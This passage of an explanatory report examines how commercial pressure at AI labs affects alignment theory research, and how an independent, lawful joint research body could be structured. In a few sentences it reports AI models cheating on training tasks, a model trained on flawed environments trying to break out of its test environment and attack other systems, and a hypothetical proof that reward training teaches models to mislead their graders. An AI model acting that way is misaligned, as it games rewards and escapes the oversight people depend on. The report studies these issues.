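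Outsiders would need a lab's review records to detect commercial pressure on what it publishes: how many papers its researchers submitted, how long each decision took, what reviewers changed and why they blocked any papers. A lab could release totals without revealing the contents of any paper. Doing so would benefit the lab, because even honest results currently arouse suspicion. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 researchers in AI safety and ethics, several of whom doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research. One pointed out that companies have a business reason to make their models look extremely robust. The interviewees were volunteers and mostly academics, so they may be more sceptical than the field as a whole. But a lab that publishes everything cannot easily prove them wrong, because its list of papers looks much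 like that of a lab that publishes only favourable results.

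## How does commercial pressure affect how researchers spend their time?

A company can reduce the amount of theory its researchers produce without blocking any papers, by giving them other work or by reserving computing power and promotions for people who improve its products. Most of the evidence concerns AI researchers in general, or safety teams that mainly ran experiments, so applying it to theorists takes some guesswork.

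### How product work displaces theory

Release deadlines have the most direct effect. A late model costs the company sales, but customers don't notice if a proof is six months late. So managers have a reason to move people onto a delayed release, including theorists whose mathematics might help. If a company borrows a theorist for three months each year and she needs another month to get back into her problem, she loses four months of research time a year.

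Promotion has a slower effect. A theorist with a 20% chance of finishing a proof in any given year has about a 51% chance of going through three annual reviews in a row without a finished proof. A colleague who works on the main model will have several releases to report in that time. In *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist at the start-up Goodfire, said that some researchers at top labs work on language models although their real interests lie elsewhere. He said they do it for "the carrot of compute and promo", and because they may get no chips if they refuse.

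Labs also ration computing power. OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Unnamed people close to the company said that executives often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas. OpenAI replied that combining research with real-world deployment speeds up feedback and makes its science more rigorous. That is a good argument for methods that researchers can try on current products, but theorists cannot use customers' feedback to check whether a guarantee will hold for a system nobody has built.

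Theorists who need chips for experiments or AI-assisted proofs must compete for them with colleagues whose work could earn the company money.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but the team lasted less than a year.

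Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that amount. About six unnamed people who knew the team's work told him that its quarterly budgets gave it far less, and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. They feared losing their jobs or company shares if they spoke openly. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike publicly confirmed part of this account when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but he gave no figures.

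Product pressure may not have been the only cause of the team's shortage of computing power. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said it had existed from the start. The sources also said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's share, so the team was at a disadvantage once he stopped coming to work.

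The promise was also vague. One source said that nobody told the team how to spread the 20% over four years. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023, the promise could have meant any of the following in the first year:

- 2,000 chips, if the team was to have 20% every year.
- 500 chips, if it was to have 5% a year.
- 100 chips, if it was to have 1% a year for three years and the other 17% in the fourth.

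The percentage also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's total had since grown to 40,000 chips, 500 would be 1.25% of it. OpenAI later told US senators that its commitment was to "AI safety" over several years, which is broader than the team's research and could include tests of current products. On the loosest reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its promise, although the team no longer exists.

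Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's criticism by calling for tight feedback loops and rigorous testing. Kahn understood this as a shift from theories about how to make future models safe to testing models under development. The team had itself done experimental work, including a study of whether a weaker model could control a stronger one, so its closure was a loss for long-term alignment research in general and only partly for theory.

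### OpenAI's alignment teams since 2024

More people left in the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, about 16 remained by August. His estimate covers several teams and doesn't separate theorists from the rest.

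OpenAI also closed a "mission alignment" team in early 2026 and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's job was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so its closure is weak evidence about alignment research.

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one vice-president, Mia Glaese, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, according to The Next Web. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* quotes a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, explained the reorganisation. He said OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, so the demands on safety staff kept growing and their work was harder to coordinate.

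Suppose each release takes a safety researcher four weeks. If the company goes from three releases a year to eight, she spends 32 weeks a year on them instead of 12, and has 20 weeks left for everything else instead of 40. The merger might still help theorists by giving them more say in how OpenAI trains its models. But it could also make long projects easier to interrupt, since the same manager is now responsible for both kinds of work.

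The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had also broken up its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from new models. OpenAI denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several more departures from safety and alignment posts, and cites a Wired report of a messy reorganisation among the teams that align OpenAI's most powerful models. None of these accounts gives the number of people still working on long-term alignment, so it's unclear whether that group has shrunk since 2024.

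### Google DeepMind in 2026

Researchers at Google, which makes its own AI chips, also complain of shortages of computing power. In 2025 Andrew Dai, then a researcher in its AI lab, noticed that the company's Gemini model could not tell from a photograph who was winning a board game. He decided he would never get enough computing power at Google to work on the problem, and left to found a start-up. He told the Los Angeles Times that Google paused some research projects for about three months in 2024 because of a large training run, and that some people abandoned their work as a result.

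Dai also said that researchers who want more computing power often choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next version of Gemini. A safety researcher in that position would find it easier to justify fixing a fault in the current model than developing a theory of how future models might deceive people.

Google once gave its researchers more freedom. Before the Brain research group merged with DeepMind, each of its researchers received credits to buy time on chips, at prices that varied with demand. Colleagues sometimes pooled their credits and used one another's while the owners were asleep or on holiday, so a small group could run a larger experiment than any member could alone. Google still reserves some computing power for individual researchers, but Dai said that the supply is tight whenever the company trains a large model.

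Dai and several other critics now run start-ups, and may want to persuade investors and recruits that people can do better work outside Google. But they gave their names, and other reports describe similar problems. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* summarises a CNBC report that many researchers are frustrated by their limited access to Google's chips, which the company also sells to rivals such as Anthropic. An unnamed source told CNBC that Google allocates capacity years ahead but can change its priorities with little notice.

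Google says that it balances customers' current needs with long-term research. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that DeepMind's frontier research gets computing capacity first, even if this limits cloud sales. This addresses the complaint that paying customers come first, but not McGrath's complaint about priorities among the researchers themselves. Frontier research presumably includes training the next Gemini, so a theorist at DeepMind could still be the last to get computing capacity.

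The lab was also under pressure to release models. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three deadlines by August 2026. One unnamed engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Another said that Google usually responds to poor results with a big reorganisation that changes priorities and moves computing power between teams. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind in August and told staff that his "primary focus" was delivering the Gemini roadmap, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

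A Google spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its autonomy in research. The engineers described heavy pressure on people who build Gemini, but none mentioned a theorist who had to stop work on a proof to help them.

### Does urgent safety work displace theory too?

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an effort the company began in April 2026 to protect its models and systems from attack. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. Some researchers who had been training models also moved to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

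Anthropic delayed some training too. In April it paused all changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks it trains models on) for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including tasks that a model could complete only by cheating. The company later paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, after Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests.

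This is Anthropic's own account, but it is specific and shows that a lab can put product work second for months. The decision also served both safety and profit. Anthropic believed its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and theft of the model would have been a commercial disaster as well as a danger to the public. A lab may find it harder to delay product work for theoretical research that offers no protection this year.

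The security effort could displace research too. Anthropic wrote that the effort took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary, but did not specify which research. Three months of checking training environments takes as much time away from a theorist's proofs as three months of preparing a chatbot for release. Resolution's founders similarly argue that urgent problems at labs draw researchers away from longer projects.

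Urgent safety work may do less damage to theory than model releases, for two reasons. First, Anthropic set conditions for ending its reassignments, whereas a company that has shipped one model usually starts on the next. Second, safety emergencies can give theorists good problems. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. A theorist could study when cheating on one kind of task leads to harmful behaviour on others, and which changes in training would prevent it.

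The two kinds of work are also hard to separate, because more releases mean more safety checks. A company that released models less often would free some of its safety staff for long-term research without hiring anyone.

Neither Anthropic's statement nor the reports on OpenAI and DeepMind record how many hours theorists spend on proofs, evaluations or product work. Job titles and team sizes are poor substitutes for those figures, because a researcher can stay on an alignment team while spending most of the week testing the next release. To measure the effect of product pressure, a lab would have to compare how the same people divided their time before and after a deadline or reorganisation.

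### Professors with two employers

A theorist can also divide her time between an industry lab and a university. Under a dual appointment, she works for both at once, perhaps four days a week at the lab and one at the university. She can also take leave from the university to work full-time at the lab for a year or two, then return to her post.

Facebook's use of dual appointments caused a dispute in 2018. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, defended them as a way for researchers to work in industry without giving up academic life. The computer scientists Benjamin Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros objected in a blog post, *You Cannot Serve Two Masters*, that such appointments harm universities and their students. The main gains and losses are as follows:

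| | What it can gain | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| University | Keeps a professor who might otherwise resign, and saves part of her salary | Time for teaching and administration, and some independence from the company |
| Company | Her expertise, and early contact with students it may want to hire | Her full attention, and some control over what she publishes |
| Students | Knowledge of how labs work, and sometimes computing power or a job | Their supervisor's time, and perhaps some freedom to choose topics and share results |

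Suppose a professor spends an hour a week with each of six doctoral students. If she is at the university only one eight-hour day a week, she has two hours left for teaching and everything else, so she will probably cut the meetings. This would hurt theory students more than most, because they gain less from a company's computing power and learn to choose good problems largely by talking to their supervisor.

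When a professor takes leave to work at an industry lab, it interrupts their supervision of students, but the leave has an end date, so the university can plan for it. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at UT Austin, took leave in 2022 and spent two years at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. His best-known project there was a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies text from an AI model.

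A language model gives each possible next word i a probability p_i. In Aaronson's method, a secret key assigns each word a random-looking number r_i between 0 and 1, and the model picks the word for which r_i^(1/p_i) is largest. Each word still appears with probability p_i, so readers notice nothing. But the chosen words tend to have high values of r_i, and anyone with the key can detect this in a long enough text.

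The watermark is elegant mathematics, but it addresses the misuse of existing chatbots rather than the control of future systems. OpenAI had not added it to ChatGPT's text when his leave ended. The case shows that a theorist at a lab may turn to a more immediate problem and still have no say in whether the company uses the solution.

The university seems to have benefited from the arrangement, since Aaronson came back and his grant later supported Li's work on debate. Nobody can tell from one case whether the leave led to this work, but the case fits the more hopeful view that researchers can bring new research problems back from industry.

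Some professors now also hold roles outside ordinary company research. Yoshua Bengio avoids most conflicts over trade secrets because his second role is at a nonprofit, LawZero, though he still has to divide his time between it, his students and his institute. Zico Kolter advises the Alignment Project and sits on the board of OpenAI, which funds the project. His board seat is not a research job, but it gives him duties to the company.

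### Notice periods and non-compete clauses

Theorists who want to leave a lab for a joint body may have to wait. A non-compete clause bars former employees from working for a competitor for a set time. During a paid notice period, often called garden leave, departing employees stay on the lab's payroll and can't start another job.

DeepMind has used non-competes to keep some staff from joining rivals for months, and has put some senior researchers on garden leave for a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). Much of this comes from unnamed former employees. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, wrote that someone from the lab asked him every week how to escape these terms. He leads AI work at Microsoft, which would like to hire such people. Google replied that its contracts meet market standards and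 that it uses non-competes selectively.

A non-compete may not stop a move to a university or nonprofit, depending on whether the contract counts the new employer as a competitor, but garden leave delays every move. A theorist who accepts a post on a two-year grant and then has to wait a year will miss half of the project, and she would miss all of a six-month project. While she waits, she keeps her salary and can think about new problems, but she may not be free to discuss them with her future colleagues.

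Whether a non-compete can delay a researcher's move depends on where she works. California law makes non-competes unenforceable, and in 2023 the state extended its ban to agreements made elsewhere. In Britain, as of April 2025, non-competes were legal if "reasonable". A researcher at a lab in California could therefore join Resolution's Berkeley office without waiting for a non-compete to expire, while one at DeepMind's London headquarters might have to wait or negotiate. TechRepublic reported that some researchers in Britain had considered moving to California for this reason.

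A lab can also agree to release a researcher early. It has little reason to refuse if she is going to a university to work on theorems that reveal nothing about its products. It has more reason to enforce the full delay if the joint body also employs people from rival labs, although bringing rivals' researchers together is one of the main purposes of pooling.

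## What rules would keep a joint body independent and lawful?

A joint body that takes companies' money needs rules that still work when its research embarrasses one of them. Because those companies are competitors, the rules must also comply with competition law. Air pollution researchers have dealt with the first problem for more than 40 years.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston, studies how air pollution affects health. Since 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the makers of vehicles and engines have each normally paid half of its core budget. When this funding began, the EPA was setting limits on exhaust fumes, manufacturers disputed the science behind them, and both wanted findings that the other would accept.

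Equal funding makes it hard for either side to claim that HEI belongs to the other. HEI also has an independent board, whose first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. Two committees of scientists work under the board. The Research Committee chooses topics and researchers and oversees the studies. The Review Committee, which has no part in that work, assesses the finished reports. HEI publishes each report with the Review Committee's commentary, whatever the results. The separation is useful because people who have chosen a study and overseen it for years have a reason to judge it favourably.

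HEI's best-known test was the dispute over the Harvard Six Cities study. The study, published in 1993, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other factors, it found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this study when it proposed limits on fine particles. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

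Harvard asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis instead. An expert panel chose a team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which received the confidential records, audited them and repeated the original calculations. The team then tested whether the link between particles and deaths held in other statistical models. In 2000 it reported finding few errors and almost the same result. The link held in most of these models, though it was stronger among people with less education. Vehicle makers, who paid half of HEI's core budget, had little to gain from this finding.

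A joint body for safety theory could copy much of HEI's structure, but air pollution is an easier subject. The EPA was going to regulate exhaust whether or not manufacturers funded research, so the manufacturers had a strong reason to want reliable findings. AI companies face much less regulatory pressure. Epidemiologists also agreed on what to count, so a second team could settle a dispute by repeating the calculation. In alignment, a second team might confirm every step of a proof and still dispute whether its assumptions describe a real system.

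Researchers can measure exhaust without a manufacturer's permission, but AI safety theorists may need access to a company's unreleased models. The Six Cities reanalysis took about three years, and an AI developer would often have replaced a model before a check that slow was finished.

### Influence without interference

HEI's rules mainly protect research after somebody has decided to do it. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued that companies can shape a whole field before that decision is made. They compared large technology companies to the tobacco companies that once funded medical research. At four leading universities, more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

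Their argument holds even if nobody suppresses a paper. Suppose 50 theorists try to improve a safety method that companies already use, and another 50 look for proofs that it must fail. Companies fund one doctoral student for each of 30 theorists in the first group, and no students in the second. When the students graduate, 80 people are working on improvements and 50 on proofs of failure. The first group has grown from 50% of the field to 62%, although every researcher has been honest and free to publish.

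There are several replies to the concern that company money biases research. Tobacco companies denied a danger that their own scientists had found, whereas the heads of several AI companies publicly warn about their products. Companies also seek out successful professors, so a high share of professors with company funding doesn't show that the money changed their work. In theoretical research, no sponsor can make an invalid proof valid. Philanthropists and governments have preferences too, so removing company money would shrink the field without making it neutral.

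These replies weaken the comparison with tobacco more than they weaken the argument about selection. A company that warns about superintelligence may still prefer not to pay for proofs that its own training method fails. A valid proof can also mislead if a funder encouraged convenient assumptions. OpenAI says its money doesn't affect which projects the Alignment Project selects. That addresses direct interference, but a sponsor can also shape a field by deciding which funds to support.

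A joint body can protect its independence by making sure that the companies funding it don't choose its research questions. Refusing all company money would be a more expensive way to do this.

### The board, the research agenda and hiring

The simplest way to control a joint body is through its board, so the rules should bar directors who work for a funder or own shares in one. The funders could agree on the first directors from a list drawn up by scientific academies, and the board could then choose its own successors for fixed terms. Many people who understand frontier AI hold shares in AI companies, so the board would know less about the subject. Funders would also find it hard to remove directors who do a poor job. The rule should cover government officials too, since the US government changed the purpose of the NIST consortium within about a year.

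Control over the research agenda is less visible. National Science Foundation centres cap each company's votes, but several companies with the same interest can still keep a project out of the budget. HEI's approach is safer because funders can suggest topics but a committee of scientists decides. A joint body could also reserve perhaps a fifth of its budget for work that tries to show where popular safety methods fail, which would correct some of the bias that Abdalla and Abdalla describe. But companies may pay less for an agenda they can't control, and in a year with few good proposals, the reserved money would go to weak ones.

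Funders also shouldn't be able to block the appointment of a critic. The board can appoint the director, and the director can appoint everyone else without the funders' approval. Researchers who still own shares in a company should not assess its methods. That limits what many former lab employees can work on until they sell their shares, which may discourage some of them from joining.

A company can also hire its critics away from the joint body. The funders would take a serious legal risk if they tried to prevent this by all promising not to recruit the body's staff. In 2010 the US Department of Justice took action against Google, Apple and four other companies over agreements not to approach one another's employees. A joint body would do better to offer long contracts and ask each company to waive non-compete clauses for staff who want to join it. Long contracts carry a financial risk,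 because the body must keep paying people even if their research isn't working.

### Publication, ownership and a funder's exit

Letting a sponsor delay a paper for a year may have much the same effect as letting it block publication. The body can limit this power by setting a short deadline for objections, after which researchers may publish, and by accepting only two grounds for objecting: that the draft contains confidential information the sponsor supplied, or that somebody could use the result to cause serious harm. Damage to a sponsor's reputation would not count. People without ties to any funder should judge the objections, and the body should publish the number it receives each year. With a deadline of only a few weeks, reviewers will sometimes miss a real danger, and companies may tell researchers less.

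Ownership matters less for theorems than for what people build from them. If one funder could get an exclusive licence to a proof-checking tool, or a patent on a training method based on a shared theorem, the other funders would have paid for their rival's advantage. The body can prevent this by releasing its software as open source and refusing all exclusive licences. Each company would keep what it owned before joining. But giving non-members access to everything makes the free-rider problem worse.

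The last danger is that a funder leaves or threatens to. Funders can weaken this threat by paying in advance and agreeing to forfeit the money if they leave. These terms make it harder to persuade companies to join, and the body has to leave part of its money unspent.

### Access to unreleased models

Some theorists need to know whether a proof's assumptions hold in a frontier model. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that some staff at METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of advanced AI models, now had "employee-like access". The arrangement shows what kind of access a company may accept.

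Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help attackers or competitors. Outside evaluators can see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report, gives the main terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted content.

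Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can see | Can they publish? |
|---|---|---|
| First | What they need for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but subject to redactions they can challenge publicly |
| Third, which METR has | Roughly what an employee sees | On similar terms to the second level |

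If a joint body accepted the first level, it would give a company the power over papers that the body's charter is supposed to prevent. The second level is a reasonable minimum, though a company might refuse it. Before the October announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to NDTV's summary of a Reuters report. The companies also choose their own evaluators.

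Two reviews from November 2026 show how redaction rights can work in practice. They came from a separate agreement that began before METR had employee-like access, so they don't test the October terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR was therefore able to publish a judgement that was partly unwelcome.

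METR had less freedom to publish its evidence. It wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Some redactions may well be justified. A year earlier, METR had judged those in another Anthropic risk report to be reasonable on balance.

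The Six Cities researchers also used records that the public could not see, but that secrecy protected the study's participants, whereas Anthropic was itself under review and decided what to keep secret.

Redaction would do more damage to a theorem than to an evaluation. Readers can give some weight to a redacted evaluation if they trust the evaluator, but nobody can apply a theorem whose assumptions are secret. Theorists should therefore agree in advance which facts about a model they may publish. They can often state a result for a broad class of training methods and leave out a company's exact settings.

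Theorists may also need different information than evaluators do. A learning theorist studying when a network develops a behaviour would want copies of the model from different stages of training and the rewards it received, but not customer data. She might also need to know the architecture, which is off limits even to METR.

In return, a company can reasonably demand good security. METR (2026) describes measures such as automatically monitoring for unauthorised access to data, escalating security alerts not resolved within 12 hours, and running tests and audits at least once a year. Paying for similar measures would leave a joint body with less money for research.

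Free model access also makes a research body somewhat dependent on the companies that provide it. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it has accepted model access and tokens from companies it assesses. A joint body's contracts should therefore let a company suspend access only after a security breach.

### What US antitrust law allows

Even a fully independent body could expose its funders to antitrust liability. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal per se, normally condemning them without weighing their effects. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, under which the benefits to competition may outweigh the harm.

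Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to reassure companies that wanted to do research together. It extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to organisations that develop standards in 2004. Joint research is still subject to antitrust rules, but courts must judge it by the rule of reason. Members of a joint venture can also limit their potential damages by notifying the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing a written agreement. A start-up that proved the venture had cost it $2 million could then recover roughly that amount, rather than the usual three times its loss, or $6 million.

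*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how this law applies to AI companies. The law's list of protected activities begins with "theoretical analysis", which fits a contract to fund safety theorems well. The law does not protect agreements that restrict the sale of members' products or divide a market between them, or exchanges of price and cost information that the research doesn't need.

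Three companies can therefore pay for a proof that a certain training method is dangerous and publish it. What they do next is the harder legal question. Felstead considers four ways in which companies might pause work on dangerous models, using a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides on its own to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
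| They sign a contract to pause if a model fails a safety test | High, because a court may see an agreement to limit output |
| Each promises a shared auditor that it will pause if any company's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help their case |
| They pause because a law requires it | None |

Felstead thinks that most safety collaboration short of an agreed pause would probably survive a legal challenge. The main problem is uncertainty, because private companies and state governments can sue, as can the federal agencies, and a company's lawyers may prefer no collaboration to a small risk of a long case. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included a "safety zone" for joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Felstead doubts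 that this would have helped frontier AI companies, since there are so few of them, and proposes new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety. In the meantime, companies can ask the Department of Justice how it would respond to a specific plan.

A narrow new law may be on its way. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) says that a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had reportedly become part of a defence bill. It would create a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Kitson thought AI legislation was unlikely before the end of 2026. Theorists have little need for the exemption because the 1984 law already covers most of what they do. The exemption would not protect an agreement to delay products either.

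OpenAI has decided not to wait for an exemption. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that its work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been under way for several weeks and that collective safety mattered more than getting one.

### The standards body that three companies are planning

Part of that work concerns a body that would set safety standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the discussions on 15 September. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. By late September it had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end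 of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight.

Government oversight had been part of earlier plans. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body with US government backing, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that the White House had considered a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

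SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify independent auditors. The companies had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or who could join. Critics worried that it would make the market harder to enter, especially for developers of open models. The planners had considered Barnes and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers, although they had not yet approached everyone on their list. Both know the subject well, but Barnes runs an organisation that evaluates Anthropic, and Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

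The 2004 extension of the research law might not protect SAFA. It covers standards organisations that have open procedures, balance different interests, allow appeals and work by consensus. Three companies that wrote standards for absent rivals would have trouble meeting those conditions. The extension also protects the organisation itself rather than the companies that take part.

SAFA would not be a joint body for theory, and it would be better to keep it separate from one. Standards bodies can use published theorems without employing the people who prove them. If the same organisation both studied a training method and decided whether companies could use it, its funders would have a much stronger reason to interfere with the research.

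### A £30 million example

Suppose a government and three AI companies, A, B and C, set up an independent institute for safety theory with £30 million over five years. The government pays 40%, or £12 million, and each company pays 20%, or £6 million. The institute can spend £6 million a year, enough for 50 researchers at £120,000 each, including overheads.

The companies provide £18 million of the £30 million, a larger share than industry normally pays at HEI. If votes were proportional to funding, the companies could outvote the government whenever they agreed among themselves, so no funder has a vote. Seven independent directors run the institute. One committee of scientists chooses the research, and another reviews the results and rules on requests for delay.

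Each company pays for two years at the start, then for one more year at the beginning of the second, third and fourth years, so it is always a year ahead. Suppose A leaves at the end of the second year, after a paper criticises its training method. It has paid £3.6 million and refuses to pay the remaining £2.4 million. Because A has already paid its share of the third year, the institute can still spend £6 million that year. Even if the institute never recovers the rest, it has £4.8 million for each of the last two years, enough for 40 researchers. Without the advance payments, ten people might have lost their jobs as soon as A left.

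The government's contribution must not depend on A's. If the government had promised only to match company money in the same ratio, A's departure would also have removed £800,000 a year of public money. A could then have threatened the institute with a loss of £2 million a year rather than £1.2 million.

These rules would not save the institute if all three companies left at the same time. It could finish the third year as planned, but would then have only the government's £2.4 million a year, enough for 20 researchers. A larger share of public funding would be the best protection, if the government could afford it.

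B stays, but wants to delay a paper in which a theorist at the institute proves that a common way of rewarding models eventually teaches them to mislead the people who grade them. She used details of B's training to check that her assumptions were realistic. Under the charter, funders have 30 days to comment on a draft, and the review committee has another 14 days to rule on any objection. No delay can extend beyond 90 days after the funders receive the draft.

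On day 25, B makes three objections:

- The draft reveals two confidential settings from B's training. The committee agrees, and the theorist removes them. Her theorem covers a whole class of reward methods, so it still holds.
- Attackers could use the result. The committee finds that the proof explains a fault in training but gives no practical help to an attacker. If it had found a real danger, it could have held the paper until day 90 while B worked on a fix.
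- The paper could hurt B's planned sale of shares. The charter doesn't recognise this as a reason, so the committee rejects it.

The paper comes out by day 44, with a note that the theorist removed two settings at B's request and that the theorem doesn't depend on them. Under SMU's terms, B could have asked for a delay of up to a year.

B can still retaliate by refusing to renew the institute's access to its models. The theorist could continue with C's models or open ones, but she might no longer be able to check whether B had fixed the problem.

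After the paper appears, C suggests that all three companies hold back any model trained this way for six months. That may be a sensible precaution, but the 1984 law would not protect such an agreement, even if the companies made it at an institute meeting. The institute's lawyer should end the discussion. Each company can still decide on its own to wait, and the government can propose a law that requires all of them to wait.
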